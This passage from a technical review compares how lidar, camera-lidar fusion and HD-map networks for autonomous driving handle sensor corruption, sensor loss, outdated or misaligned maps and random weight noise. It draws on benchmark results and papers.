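The cross-sensor corruption does the most harm to CenterPoint and is among the three worst in every column. Wet ground does little damage on nuScenes. Otherwise the ranking is not stable; for example, crosstalk is the worst corruption for MinkUNet on nuScenes and the mildest on SemanticKITTI.

*Robo3D* attributes such differences between datasets to the sensors and the way the data were collected. For crosstalk, a simpler explanation is that the benchmark displaces a larger share of the points on nuScenes (3% to 12%) than on SemanticKITTI (0.6% to 1%). The "heavy" severity level is therefore not comparable between the two datasets.

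The amount of corruption can't explain every result, though. GFNet, a network that combines two flattened views of the point cloud, scores 66.8 under crosstalk on nuScenes, far above MinkUNet. On SemanticKITTI, with about a tenth as many displaced points, GFNet falls from 63.0 to 17.1. Under motion blur, MinkUNet loses almost half its score on SemanticKITTI and almost nothing on nuScenes, although the jitter is no larger on SemanticKITTI. Both studies suggest that networks trained on dense 64-beam scans learn to rely on fine geometric detail, which jitter destroys. Whatever the cause, a lidar robustness score seems to apply only to one network trained on one dataset, so it would be risky to assume it holds for another car with a different lidar.

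### Have newer lidar networks become more robust?

Abou Haidar and colleagues report that they retrained every network, but nearly all of their scores on corrupted data for the older networks match the 2023 figures to the decimal. The new evidence therefore comes mostly from FRNet and HARP-NeXt. With MinkUNet as the reference at 100%, their mCE is 103.7% and 105.7% on nuScenes, and 99.5% and 105.9% on SemanticKITTI, so the newer networks are no better than MinkUNet on average. On nuScenes, they do much better than MinkUNet in fog, snow and crosstalk, but their losses under motion blur offset those gains.

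Real changes of scene reduce accuracy more than most of the simulated ones. The same team tested networks trained on nuScenes on scans of Paris, some of them in rain, recorded with the same model of lidar. MinkUNet's mIoU fell from 73.5 to 32.5 and HARP-NeXt's from 77.1 to 28.7. When the training data came from the 64-beam lidar instead, FRNet fell from 66.0 to 3.4 in Paris, but only to 51.1 under the simulated cross-sensor corruption. The Paris test changes the city and the weather as well as the sensor, so the simulation isn't responsible for the whole gap. Still, a developer who relied on the simulated figure to plan a switch of lidar would greatly underestimate the drop in accuracy.

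Training can recover part of the lost accuracy. In *Robo3D*, mixing pieces of different scans into one training scene cut MinkUNet's mCE on SemanticKITTI from 100% to 86.0% and raised its clean score from 62.8 to 69.2. The benchmark's own method trains two copies of the network together, one on the full scan and one on a scan with many of its points removed, and penalises differences between their outputs. It also randomly varies the size of the small boxes into which the network sorts the points. Together, these techniques brought the mCE down to 83.2% but lowered the clean score by about one point.

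Even the fastest network in the nuScenes test, HARP-NeXt, was also slower than the lidar when run on an embedded computer of the kind that robots and vehicles carry. It processed 14.1 scans a second, and the lidar delivers 20.

### Small detectors trained on half-corrupted data

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) tried to make lidar perception both robust and fast. They made one corrupted copy of every clean training scan, so half of the training data were corrupted. The six corruptions were fewer points, extra points, jitter, background clutter, rain and snow, all at severity 4 of 5. They then trained slimmed-down versions of two detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, on the KITTI and ONCE datasets.

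They also fixed the order of the training scans. Seven existing detectors processed each scan in its clean and corrupted versions, and a score measured how much their output changed:

u = Δ_score + Δ_box + 0.5 · Δ_miss

Δ_score is the average change in confidence, Δ_box is the average loss of overlap between matching boxes, and Δ_miss is the share of boxes with no match. In every round, training went from the least to the most affected scans.

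The table gives the results for cars on KITTI. "Retrained" is the full-size detector trained on the same half-corrupted mix. Accuracy is average precision, and time and memory were measured on clean scans with a desktop graphics card.

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Time per scan (ms) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 80.7 | 61.0 | 48.0 | 408 |
| PointRCNN, retrained | 80.0 | 64.7 | 46.9 | 408 |
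| PointRCNN, compact | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 188 |
| SECOND, original | 81.6 | 62.2 | 12.7 | 292 |
| SECOND, retrained | 78.0 | 67.8 | 12.7 | 292 |
| SECOND, compact | 79.1 | 67.1 | 11.8 | 226 |

Across both datasets and three object classes, the compact detectors scored 4.03 points higher than the originals on corrupted scans, while using 14.4% less computing time and 38.0% less memory. Results for the retrained detectors show that the robustness comes from the corrupted training data and that slimming the network reduces it only slightly. In a separate test, though, the full-size PointRCNN reached 67.1 on corrupted scans when trained on data in the special order, nearly 3 points more than the compact version trained in that order.

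Pedestrian detection benefited less than car detection. On KITTI, SECOND's pedestrian score on clean scans dropped from 51.2 to 45.0, while its score on corrupted scans rose by less than one point. Gains also shrank with distance. For cars on ONCE, PointRCNN's score rose by 15 points within 30 metres but by only 0.02 beyond 50 metres, presumably because a distant car returns so few lidar points that no training order can make up for losing them.

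The test corruptions were of the same types and severity as the training corruptions, so these gains were measured only for faults the developer had correctly anticipated. Han and colleagues did not measure the time or computation needed to prepare the data with seven detectors. On ONCE, even the compact PointRCNN takes half a second per scan, which is far too slow for a moving car.

### How a BEV network joins camera and lidar

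Most of these lidar networks have no other sensor to fall back on. A car with cameras and lidar might be expected to do better, since the cameras still work when the lidar fails. Whether it does depends on how the network joins the two. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, describe the sequence in BEVFusion, a widely used fusion network:

1. One network turns the camera images into features, and another does the same with the point cloud.
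2. BEVFusion places the camera features on a top-down map using estimated distances, as BEVDet does. Lidar features already have a position.
3. Both sets of features now lie on the same grid, so each patch of road has a list of camera numbers and a list of lidar numbers. The network joins the two lists end to end.
4. Convolutional layers mix the lists and correct small misalignments between them.
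5. A detection head turns the result into boxes.

No step in this sequence checks the quality of a list. The mixing weights are fixed after training, which used clean data from both sensors.

A simplified example shows why this is a problem. Take one patch of road, and let the camera feature c and the lidar feature l both be close to 1 if a car is there and close to 0 if not. The camera's distance estimates are rough, so c has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. For l the figure is 0.2. The network computes s = w_c·c + w_l·l, where the two weights add up to 1, and reports a car if s is above 0.5. The weights with the smallest average squared error are:

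w_l = 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.9 and w_c = 0.1

If the lidar fails, l becomes 0 everywhere. A car in plain view of the cameras then scores about 0.1, and the network almost always misses it. A network with only a camera would have learned w_c = 1 and would detect the car about 80% of the time, with a fair number of false alarms. The fusion network receives the same camera image but makes little use of it, because its training did not require more.

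In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) cut off the lidar in two versions of BEVFusion and in a related network, GraphBEV. The mean average precision (mAP) of all three fell from 67–69 to 0.0, while a camera-only detector in the same study scored 32.6. Essl and colleagues independently found nearly the same collapse, with an mAP of 1.1 for BEVFusion on cameras alone.

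Losing part of the lidar can also be worse than having none. With all six cameras working and the lidar's view narrowed to 120 degrees, BEVFusion scored 20.2 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, well below the camera-only detector. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.0 for the same fault, and 41.5 for a BEVFusion trained with a narrowed lidar view. So the cameras had been supplying enough information all along, but BEVFusion left much of it unused after ordinary training.

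Losing all the cameras does much less harm than losing the lidar. BEVFusion still scores about 56 without cameras, because it relies mostly on lidar features. But it doesn't make full use of the lidar data, since a network that Essl and colleagues trained for this situation scored 64.5 from lidar alone.

### Removing sensors at random during training

If a network relies on lidar because lidar was always present during training, an obvious remedy is modality dropout, which removes it from some training samples. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors for half of the samples, cameras alone for a quarter and lidar alone for the other quarter.

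On its own, this raised BEVFusion's score without lidar from 0.0 to only 12.1 and lowered its score on clean data from 66.9 to 56.1. This may be because training has to settle on one fixed set of weights for both cases, and the compromise suits neither. In the toy example, the best camera weight is 0.1 with lidar and 1 without it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added parts that change the mix from one scan to the next, in a system they call Grace-BEV. It places the camera features on the map in two ways. Path A uses the lidar to help with distances, and path B uses only the images. A small router network looks at the lidar features and computes a number α between 0 and 1:

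F_img = α · F_A + (1 − α) · F_B

A second gate then rescales the camera and lidar features in each patch before they reach the detection head. Training has three phases. In the first, Path B learns to work without lidar. In the second, the router and the gate train with modality dropout while the image and lidar backbones stay frozen. In the third, all the parts train together, still with modality dropout.

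The tests cover total lidar failure, a field of view narrowed to 120 degrees, a reduction from 32 beams to 4, the loss of lidar points on objects at a rate of 0.5, and the loss of all six cameras. The table gives the mAP for each test.

| Network | Clean | No lidar | 120° lidar | 4 beams | Objects missing | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 56.2 |
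| BEVFusion with dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 22.5 | 44.1 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 59.9 | 63.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 54.3 | 67.1 | 62.1 |

Without lidar, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only detector. It is sensible to call this graceful degradation, because a car whose lidar fails does about as well as a car that never had one. MEFormer, a transformer-based network from 2024, does better in every column except the last, but it has about twice as many weights. Grace-BEV's main advantage is that it adds only 1.2 million weights to an existing network.

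For Grace-BEV, including some training samples without lidar matters more than how many there are. With none, the model scores 5.2 when the lidar is dead. With 10% it scores 22.1, and raising the share above 25% brings no further gain. If training never removes the cameras, the score without cameras falls from 63.6 to 34.8. If training skips the camera-only first phase, the score on clean data is only 23.4.

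When the lidar is dead, the router gives an mAP of 32.8 with an average α of about 0.49, but fixing α at 0.5 gives only 24.1. This gap is hard to explain. The router takes only lidar features as input, and with a dead lidar those should be the same for every scan, so α should hardly vary and the two settings should give nearly the same score. Using path B alone (α = 0) gives 31.6, so most of the recovery seems to come from having a camera path that doesn't need lidar, and the router's contribution is less certain.

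Randomly removing a sensor during training has worked better in other designs. Essl and colleagues average the camera and lidar features when both are present and pass on the remaining one unchanged when one is missing, which keeps the feature values in the same range. This raised BEVFusion's camera-only mAP from 1.1 to 20.0 with no loss on clean data. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained with a dropout probability of 15% and kept 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. The poor result for plain BEVFusion with dropout therefore probably comes from that architecture and training schedule, and is only weak evidence against the technique.

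A sensor that sends bad data is harder to handle than one that sends none. Essl and colleagues tested how much of its clean NDS a network keeps on average under five corruptions, including fog, motion blur and misaligned sensors. Their method raised that share only from 74.9% to 76.8%. In the heaviest simulated snow, Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion's mAP from 0.5 to 2.5. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes corrupted data from one sensor as a recurring cause of failure in fusion, with losses of 5 to 16 percentage points in a task that labels every point and separates individual objects. Its network gives camera features less weight when it estimates that they are unreliable. Under sensor failures, this network lost 1.2 points, while a strong competing network lost about 5.

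### Should a car have lidar at all?

These results bear on a long-running dispute between Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's cars drive on cameras, and the company argues that more kinds of sensor add confusion, because when the lidar and the camera disagree, the system may trust the wrong one. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, and Waymo argues that a car needs this redundancy because each kind of sensor fails under different conditions. US regulators have investigated Tesla's system over its performance in poor visibility.

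Tesla is right that a second sensor can do harm, since one fusion network scores zero even with six working cameras. Sensors can also disagree when neither is broken. When the camera and lidar data were spatially misaligned in tests by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion's NDS fell from 70.3 to between 58.4 and 42.4, depending on the severity of the misalignment.

But the harm comes largely from how developers build and train the network. Without lidar, Grace-BEV, UniBEV and MEFormer each score at least as well as the camera-only detector in the same study. A developer who uses such a design therefore loses little or nothing compared with a camera-only detector when the lidar fails. While the lidar works, fusion roughly doubles the camera-only mAP on clean data.

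Zhang and colleagues simulated five kinds of weather at five severities each, using settings from Dong (2023), *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*. That paper's corrupted version of nuScenes is also called nuScenes-C, but it is a different collection from the *Robo3D* set. Ordinary BEVFusion beat the camera-only network DETR3D in all 25 settings, scoring 62.1 against 2.0 in the darkest night setting. It also beat the lidar-only network CenterPoint in every setting except the three heaviest levels of snow (at level 4, for example, it scored 7.0 against 11.9). So conflict between sensors sometimes does more harm than the second sensor does good, but in these snow tests the car would have been better off without the camera.

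Waymo's argument has a weak point too, because redundancy works best when the sensors fail at different times. Fog and snow affect cameras and lidar together. Ding and colleagues applied heavy corruptions to each sensor separately and then to both:

| Heavy corruption | mAP lost, camera only affected | mAP lost, lidar only affected | mAP lost, both affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
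| Snow | 5.5 | 3.7 | 12.1 |
| Motion blur | 4.3 | 10.9 | 17.7 |

In each case BEVFusion lost more than the sum of the two separate losses. A safety case based on testing one sensor at a time while the other works normally would underestimate the effect of a snowstorm. Radar copes better with fog and snow and might help, but Essl and colleagues discarded the radar data in nuScenes, and the other fusion tests also used only cameras and lidar.

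The experiments are much weaker evidence about Tesla's cars. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours of driving, and the camera-only detectors are small research networks. Tesla can train on video from millions of cars, which may narrow the gap in distance estimates that makes lidar so valuable in these tests. Missing a parked car on a side street also lowers mAP as much as missing a car straight ahead, although only the second is likely to change how the vehicle should drive. To settle the dispute, someone would have to train a camera-only system and a fusion system on equally large datasets, let both drive, and count the collisions.

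## What happens when the map is wrong?

A stored map doesn't depend on the weather, so it can supply lane positions when snow hides the markings from both cameras and lidar. But the map a driving system uses can be wrong. A stored map may be outdated or incomplete. Even a correct map can be misaligned with the road if the vehicle misjudges its own position or heading. A vehicle that builds its own map while driving may build it from corrupted sensor data.

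These errors differ in how much they affect and how long they last. An edge missing from a stored map affects only one spot, but it affects every car that passes until someone updates the map. A wrong position estimate shifts the whole map, often for just a few seconds. An error in a map built while driving usually lasts as long as the bad sensor data.

### A missing road edge in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. The collision injured no one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

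- The pole stands within the boundaries of the road, and the map has no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gives the pole a low damage score.
- The pole is in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would make the car keep its distance.

By this account, either a complete map or a higher damage score could have prevented the collision on its own. Waymo changed both the software and the map. The recall covered 672 vehicles, all of which had the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the collision.

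### How false lanes affect predictions of other road users

Driving systems also use the map to predict where other road users will go, because a car usually follows its lane. In a typical test, a prediction network receives a lane map and two seconds of a vehicle's past movement, and produces six possible paths for the next three seconds. The final error is the distance between the vehicle's true end position and the nearest of the six predicted end positions.

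Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, deleted up to 10% of the map points around the vehicle's actual path. The errors of two existing networks, DenseTNT and PRIME, increased several-fold. The error of their own network, PiH, increased by only 20–30%, which would raise its final error from 1.20 metres to about 1.5 metres.

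DenseTNT and PRIME build their candidate paths from mapped lanes, so if a lane is missing, the correct path may be missing too. PiH chooses among 80 candidates, of which 16 follow mapped roads and 64 are typical paths from recorded driving. The test is harsh because the team used the vehicle's true future path to choose which points to delete. A random gap of the same size would often fall on a lane that the vehicle never uses.

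Prediction networks can also rely on the map too little. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, added bends to the road ahead in recorded scenes and treated the altered road as the true one. In more than 60% of scenes, they found a change that made networks predict off-road driving. Because they searched for harmful bends, this figure does not estimate how often predictions fail on ordinary roads. For a double turn, *Stay on Track* (2023) reports that off-road predictions rose from 0.7% to 63.9% for the network LaneGCN and from 1.7% to 67.1% for MultiPath++. Both networks had a correct map of the altered road, but their predictions often left it.

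Retraining on the altered scenes cut the off-road rate by 30–40%. Another approach is to penalise off-road predictions during training. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), a combination of such penalties cut the Autobots network's off-road score from 1.93 to 1.01 on original nuScenes roads and from 4.69 to 3.09 on altered ones. Even with the penalties, the score was about three times as high on altered roads as on original ones.

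The method in *Stay on Track* worked much better. It describes each position by its distance along and across the lane, and off-road predictions rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But this makes the predictions depend heavily on the map, so an outdated lane would probably cause errors. Developers should therefore test the same network with both missing lanes and unfamiliar roads, since fixing one problem may worsen the other.

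Prediction networks can use a map built by another network instead of a surveyed one. In *VectorMapNet* (2022), replacing the true map with a network-built one changed the miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The miss rate is the share of cases in which all six predictions end too far from the true position. But most prediction networks treat the map as certain, so if a mapping network wrongly draws a sharp turn, the predicted path will be "confident yet incorrect", as *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) puts it.

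In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Gu, Song and colleagues had map-building networks estimate their own uncertainty and pass it to the prediction network, which improved predictions by up to 15%. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports gains of up to 23.6%, but the effect depended on how the vehicle whose path was being predicted was moving.

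### A correct map in the wrong place

To use a stored map, a vehicle needs estimates of its position and heading. If the heading estimate is wrong by an angle θ, a point at distance d shifts sideways by about d · sin θ. An error of 0.5 degrees shifts a lane 60 metres ahead by 60 × 0.0087 ≈ 0.52 metres, but a lane 10 metres ahead by only about 9 centimetres. A position error shifts near and distant lanes by the same amount.

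A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so a shift of 0.52 metres uses up most of that margin. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, 2019) calculates error limits from US road geometry and vehicle sizes. On local streets, the limits are 0.29 metres sideways and 0.50 degrees in heading, so the half-degree error in the example is at the limit. On freeways, they are 0.57 metres and 1.50 degrees.

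In *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Joint Localization, Perception, and Prediction*, Phillips, Martinez and colleagues (2021) measured how position and heading errors affect a network that detects road users and predicts their movements from lidar data and a map. Errors of up to 25 centimetres or 0.5 degrees made almost no difference. Position errors of up to 80 centimetres lowered the detection score by about 2% and made the five-second predictions 0.05 metres less accurate. Heading errors of up to 3 degrees lowered the score by about 7% and made the predictions 0.30 metres less accurate.

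These figures slightly overstate the network's tolerance, because the team drew each error at random between zero and the stated maximum, in either direction. With a maximum of 3 degrees, the average size of the error was 1.5 degrees. The network could also still detect vehicles directly from the lidar data. Planning depends more on the map. In one of the team's examples, errors of 10 centimetres and 1.5 degrees sent the planned path into oncoming traffic.

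Position errors during data collection can also have a lasting effect on a network's weights. Carmakers could collect training data cheaply from ordinary cars driving through mapped areas, using the existing map as the correct answer. If a car misjudges its position, that answer is in the wrong place. In *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026) trained the map-building network MapTRv2 on such misplaced maps and tested it against correct ones.

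One error pattern imitates the loss of a satellite signal, for example in a tunnel. The position estimate drifts by up to 2 metres and 1 degree over 4 to 10 seconds, then jumps back. This lowered the network's mean average precision (mAP) from 45.8 to 38.9. When only half of the training maps had the error, the score was 43.1.

Blumberg and colleagues conclude that heading errors matter more than position errors, but their results support this only for large heading errors. A heading error that wandered by up to 0.5 degrees left the score almost unchanged, at 45.7. Adding heading errors of several degrees to random position errors lowered it from 42.1 to 34.0. The lowest score, 27.0, came from a position estimate that wandered smoothly by up to 2 metres. That test also turned the heading to match the false path, so it can't separate the two effects.

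### Maps built while driving

A vehicle that builds its own map needs no survey, but the map's accuracy depends on the vehicle's sensor data. Map-building networks usually draw pedestrian crossings, lane dividers and road boundaries as lines. Evaluators count a line as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a threshold. The final score, mean average precision (mAP), averages the results for thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. A lane line with the right shape but drawn 0.52 metres too far to the left would fail only the 0.5-metre threshold.

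*Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MapBench, which tests 31 networks and variants on nuScenes. The benchmark applies eight camera corruptions, eight lidar corruptions and, for networks that use both sensors, 13 combinations. The table shows two of the networks in all three versions. The last column gives the average share of the clean score that remains under corruption.

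| Network | Sensors | Clean mAP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Cameras | 50.3 | 49.3% |
| HIMap | Cameras | 65.5 | 56.6% |
| MapTR | Lidar | 55.6 | 55.1% |
| HIMap | Lidar | 64.3 | 59.2% |
| MapTR | Both | 62.5 | 57.1% |
| HIMap | Both | 74.3 | 41.7% |

The shares are comparable only between networks with the same sensors, because each group was tested on different corruptions. Among networks that use both sensors, HIMap scores 12 points higher than MapTR on clean data but lower under corruption, at about 31 compared with about 36.

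Snow was the most harmful camera corruption. Among the lidar corruptions, snow and the switch to a lower-resolution sensor each lowered every lidar-only network's score by more than 80%. Incomplete echo, which removes points from vehicles, did almost no harm because the networks were mapping the road, not vehicles. In *MSC-Bench*, snow reduced four networks that combine cameras and lidar to scores of only 19 to 24.

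Cameras matter more for mapping than for object detection, where BEVFusion relied mostly on lidar. In MapBench, MapTR's performance fell by 40.0% without cameras and 42.1% without lidar, while HIMap's fell by 68.9% without cameras and 41.5% without lidar. This is probably because painted lines stand out clearly in an image but are flat, so lidar can distinguish them from the asphalt only by the strength of the echo.

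Using earlier frames raised the share of its accuracy that StreamMapNet kept under camera corruption from 47.1% to 55.5%, and a newer image backbone raised BeMapNet's share from 50.3% to 57.9%. Varying the brightness and colour of training images raised MapTR's share from 41.1% to 49.3%, while rotating or flipping the images lowered it.

Hao, Wei and colleagues also recommend longer training, but the evidence is weaker. Training MapTR for 110 epochs instead of 24 lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 100% to 80.9%. However, the share of its clean-data accuracy that it kept on corrupted inputs stayed at 49.3%, so the gain came from higher accuracy on clean data.

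### Which remedies work together?

*What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines three remedies in a system called RoboMap. The first is data augmentation, which hides parts of the training images behind a grid and deletes random lidar points. The second is a fusion module that lets camera and lidar features influence each other before the network merges them. The third is modality dropout, which Grace-BEV also uses.

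RoboMap was tested on 13 corruptions, of which two affect only the cameras, two only the lidar and nine both. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each network kept, for ten of the corruptions and on average.

| Corruption | MapTR | RoboMap (MapTR) | HIMap | RoboMap (HIMap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 19.6 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Fog | 67.9 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| Motion blur | 70.0 | 89.9 | 83.8 | 90.3 |
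| Camera crash | 78.7 | 93.5 | 63.4 | 93.2 |
| Lost frames | 74.8 | 92.9 | 58.6 | 92.6 |
| Lidar crosstalk | 85.0 | 86.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Lidar cross-sensor | 98.5 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Camera crash and crosstalk | 58.1 | 79.0 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| Sensors out of alignment | 69.1 | 63.0 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| Sensors out of step in time | 76.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 69.5 | 79.1 | 67.7 | 82.0 |

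RoboMap also raised scores on clean inputs, from 62.5 to 71.5 for MapTR and from 74.3 to 77.0 for HIMap. Its biggest gains are for missing camera images, which are similar to the gaps that modality dropout creates in training. Snow remains a largely unsolved problem. Misaligned sensors reduce RoboMap's score by a larger percentage than they reduce the original networks' scores, perhaps because its fusion module relies on the data from both sensors corresponding to the same place.

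The remedies work better together than alone, especially for MapTR. Used alone, the fusion module lowered MapTR's average from 69.5% to 67.3%, while data augmentation raised it to 71.8% and modality dropout to 70.0%. Together they raised it to 79.1%. For HIMap, modality dropout alone produced most of the gain, raising the average to 77.3%. A developer who tested each remedy separately on MapTR might have rejected the fusion module and modality dropout.

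The two studies report different results for the cross-sensor fault. In MapBench, it was one of the two most harmful lidar faults for networks that use both sensors, but in the RoboMap tests, MapTR kept 98.5% of its score. The studies may have tested different faults, since MapBench deletes lidar beams, while the RoboMap study describes the fault as misalignment or calibration errors between lidars.

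More recent networks can still fail almost completely when camera images are missing. *ReSMap* (2026) reports that camera dropout cut the score of MapTracker, which uses only cameras, by 99.8%. The score of DAMap, which also uses lidar, fell by 25.9%. ReSMap adds satellite images, which a camera fault can't affect. But satellite images can be out of date, which is also the main weakness of a stored map.

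### Can a car notice and correct an outdated map?

Researchers have few real examples of outdated maps. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) searched thousands of hours of driving, recorded over more than nine months, to build the first dataset of real HD-map changes. They trained their detector on correct maps that they had altered, because real changes are infrequent.

An older way to find map changes is to detect objects in camera images and compare them with the map, but any false detection can become a false map change. *Diff-Net* (2021) instead compares learned features and marks map elements as missing or redundant. The survey *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) describes a system that detected changes with 95% accuracy using two kinds of lidar, but few mass-produced cars carry such sensors.

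A map-change detector that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one map element in 1,000 has changed, and the detector is right 95% of the time for both changed and unchanged elements. Among 1,000 elements, it would usually find the real change but also report about 50 false ones. Comparing several drives would reduce false alarms, particularly those caused by temporary differences such as parked cars.

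Detecting a change does not give the lane's new position, and *SceneEdited* (2025) warns that results from image-based detection may be too imprecise for updating a map. Another approach is to give the old map to a map-building network, which can correct it using live sensor data, but the network may simply copy the old map. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tested a network trained with accurate HD maps as an extra input. The network scored 80.7 with the map and 38.4 without it.

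Training a network on damaged maps encourages it to check the map against its sensor data. *Mind the map!* (2023) imitates old maps by deleting half of the pedestrian crossings and lane dividers, adding a few false crossings and slightly warping the rest. A second version leaves the map intact half the time, since most of a city's roads stay the same. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, 2025) also trains its network without any map, so that it can work when none is available.

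Shon and colleagues give their network a map that shows only the paths cars follow through each lane, without the painted lines that the network has to draw. The network scored 44.8 with this simpler map and 37.8 without it. Random position errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre lowered the score to 36.0 when the network had been trained with such errors and to 32.2 when it had not. A badly misplaced map can therefore be worse than none, although the comparison is not exact because the errors also misplaced the network's stored predictions from earlier frames. The errors were also far larger than Reid's limits allow, so a car that stays within those limits would probably still benefit from the map.

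*NavMapFusion* (2025) gives clearer evidence of the same effect, using ordinary navigation maps. Its network scored 26.6 with the right map and 17.8 with a map of another place, while a comparable network without a map scored 22.4. After training in which 10% of the maps showed the wrong place, it scored 24.7 with the right map and 24.0 with a wrong one. The gap was then only 0.7 points, so the network had become robust largely by relying less on the map.

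## What does a small random change to every weight do?

Drift in analogue memory can move nearly every stored weight a little, even when the sensor data and the map are correct. The simplest model of this adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This happens once, so every later image passes through the same altered network.

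### How the noise adds up in one neuron

If the noise adds δ₁ to a neuron's first weight, δ₂ to the next and so on, its weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … becomes:

z′ = z + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

Each product δᵢxᵢ has a variance of σ²xᵢ². The errors are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the error in z = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + …) = σ²‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input vector. With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and σ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the output's change is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. It is this small because random errors mostly cancel. If 1,000 errors of 0.01 all pushed the output the same way, it would move by 10.

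An error of 0.32 matters much less when the input matches the pattern the neuron has learned to detect, because z is then much larger. Suppose the weights are about 0.05 in size. If the input matches the pattern, the products wᵢxᵢ all have the same sign and add up to 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, so the error is negligible. If the input is unrelated to the pattern, the products largely cancel too, so z is only about 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6, and the error is a fifth of it.

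Input noise follows the same formula with the weights and inputs swapped, so random noise with standard deviation s on each input gives the output error a variance of s²‖w‖². But sensor noise varies between pixels and frames, while weight noise is the same at every pixel and in every frame. The 3×3 edge filter from the camera example outputs 0 on plain grey road because its weights sum to zero. Noise with σ = 0.05 on all nine weights changes that sum. On grey road with a brightness of 100, the output then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 × 100 × √9 = 15, and the shift is identical at every position on the road. ReLU passes on a positive shift as a false edge signal across the whole surface, but it removes a negative shift along with any real edge too faint to overcome it.

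### From one neuron to the whole network

The same reasoning extends to the logits, the network's raw scores for each possible answer. Write θ for the list of all weights and ε for a list of random numbers with standard deviation 1. For small σ:

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε

The Jacobian, J, lists how fast each logit changes as each weight changes. Each logit's shift is again a sum of many small independent errors, so it is Gaussian too. The network changes its answer only if these shifts close the gap between the top two logits. If "car" leads "truck" by 2 and the noise changes that gap with a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of random draws make the network answer "truck". When the gap is small, much less noise is needed to change the answer.

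This formula is a straight-line approximation, so it is accurate only when the noise is small. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tested it on OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Where noise changed the model's top-scoring next word or word fragment, the formula predicted the same replacement 97.5% of the time at σ = 0.00025 and 89.7% at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. For larger noise, an engineer has to run the noisy network to find out what it does.

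For the loss L, the error that training minimises, the approximation needs one more term:

L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss in the direction of each weight. The Hessian H is a square table of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes, so the diagonal entries are the curvatures along each weight.

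Averaging over all possible draws of noise simplifies this a lot. The gradient term drops out because each random number is as likely to be positive as negative. The off-diagonal entries of H drop out because the random numbers are independent. Only the diagonal remains, and its sum is called the trace:

expected increase in loss = (σ²/2) · tr(H)

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction, so within this approximation no change to the weights can lower it. Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ quadruples the expected increase in loss. A few weights can cause most of this increase. For example, if two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1, noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 0.005 × 101 ≈ 0.5 to the loss on average, nearly all of it from the first weight. A flat minimum is one where these curvatures are small.

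Murray and Edwards made an early version of this argument for multilayer networks in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. They expanded the loss under weight noise into the original loss plus penalty terms, and predicted from those terms that training with noise would make a network more tolerant of faults. Their simulations on two classification problems supported the prediction.

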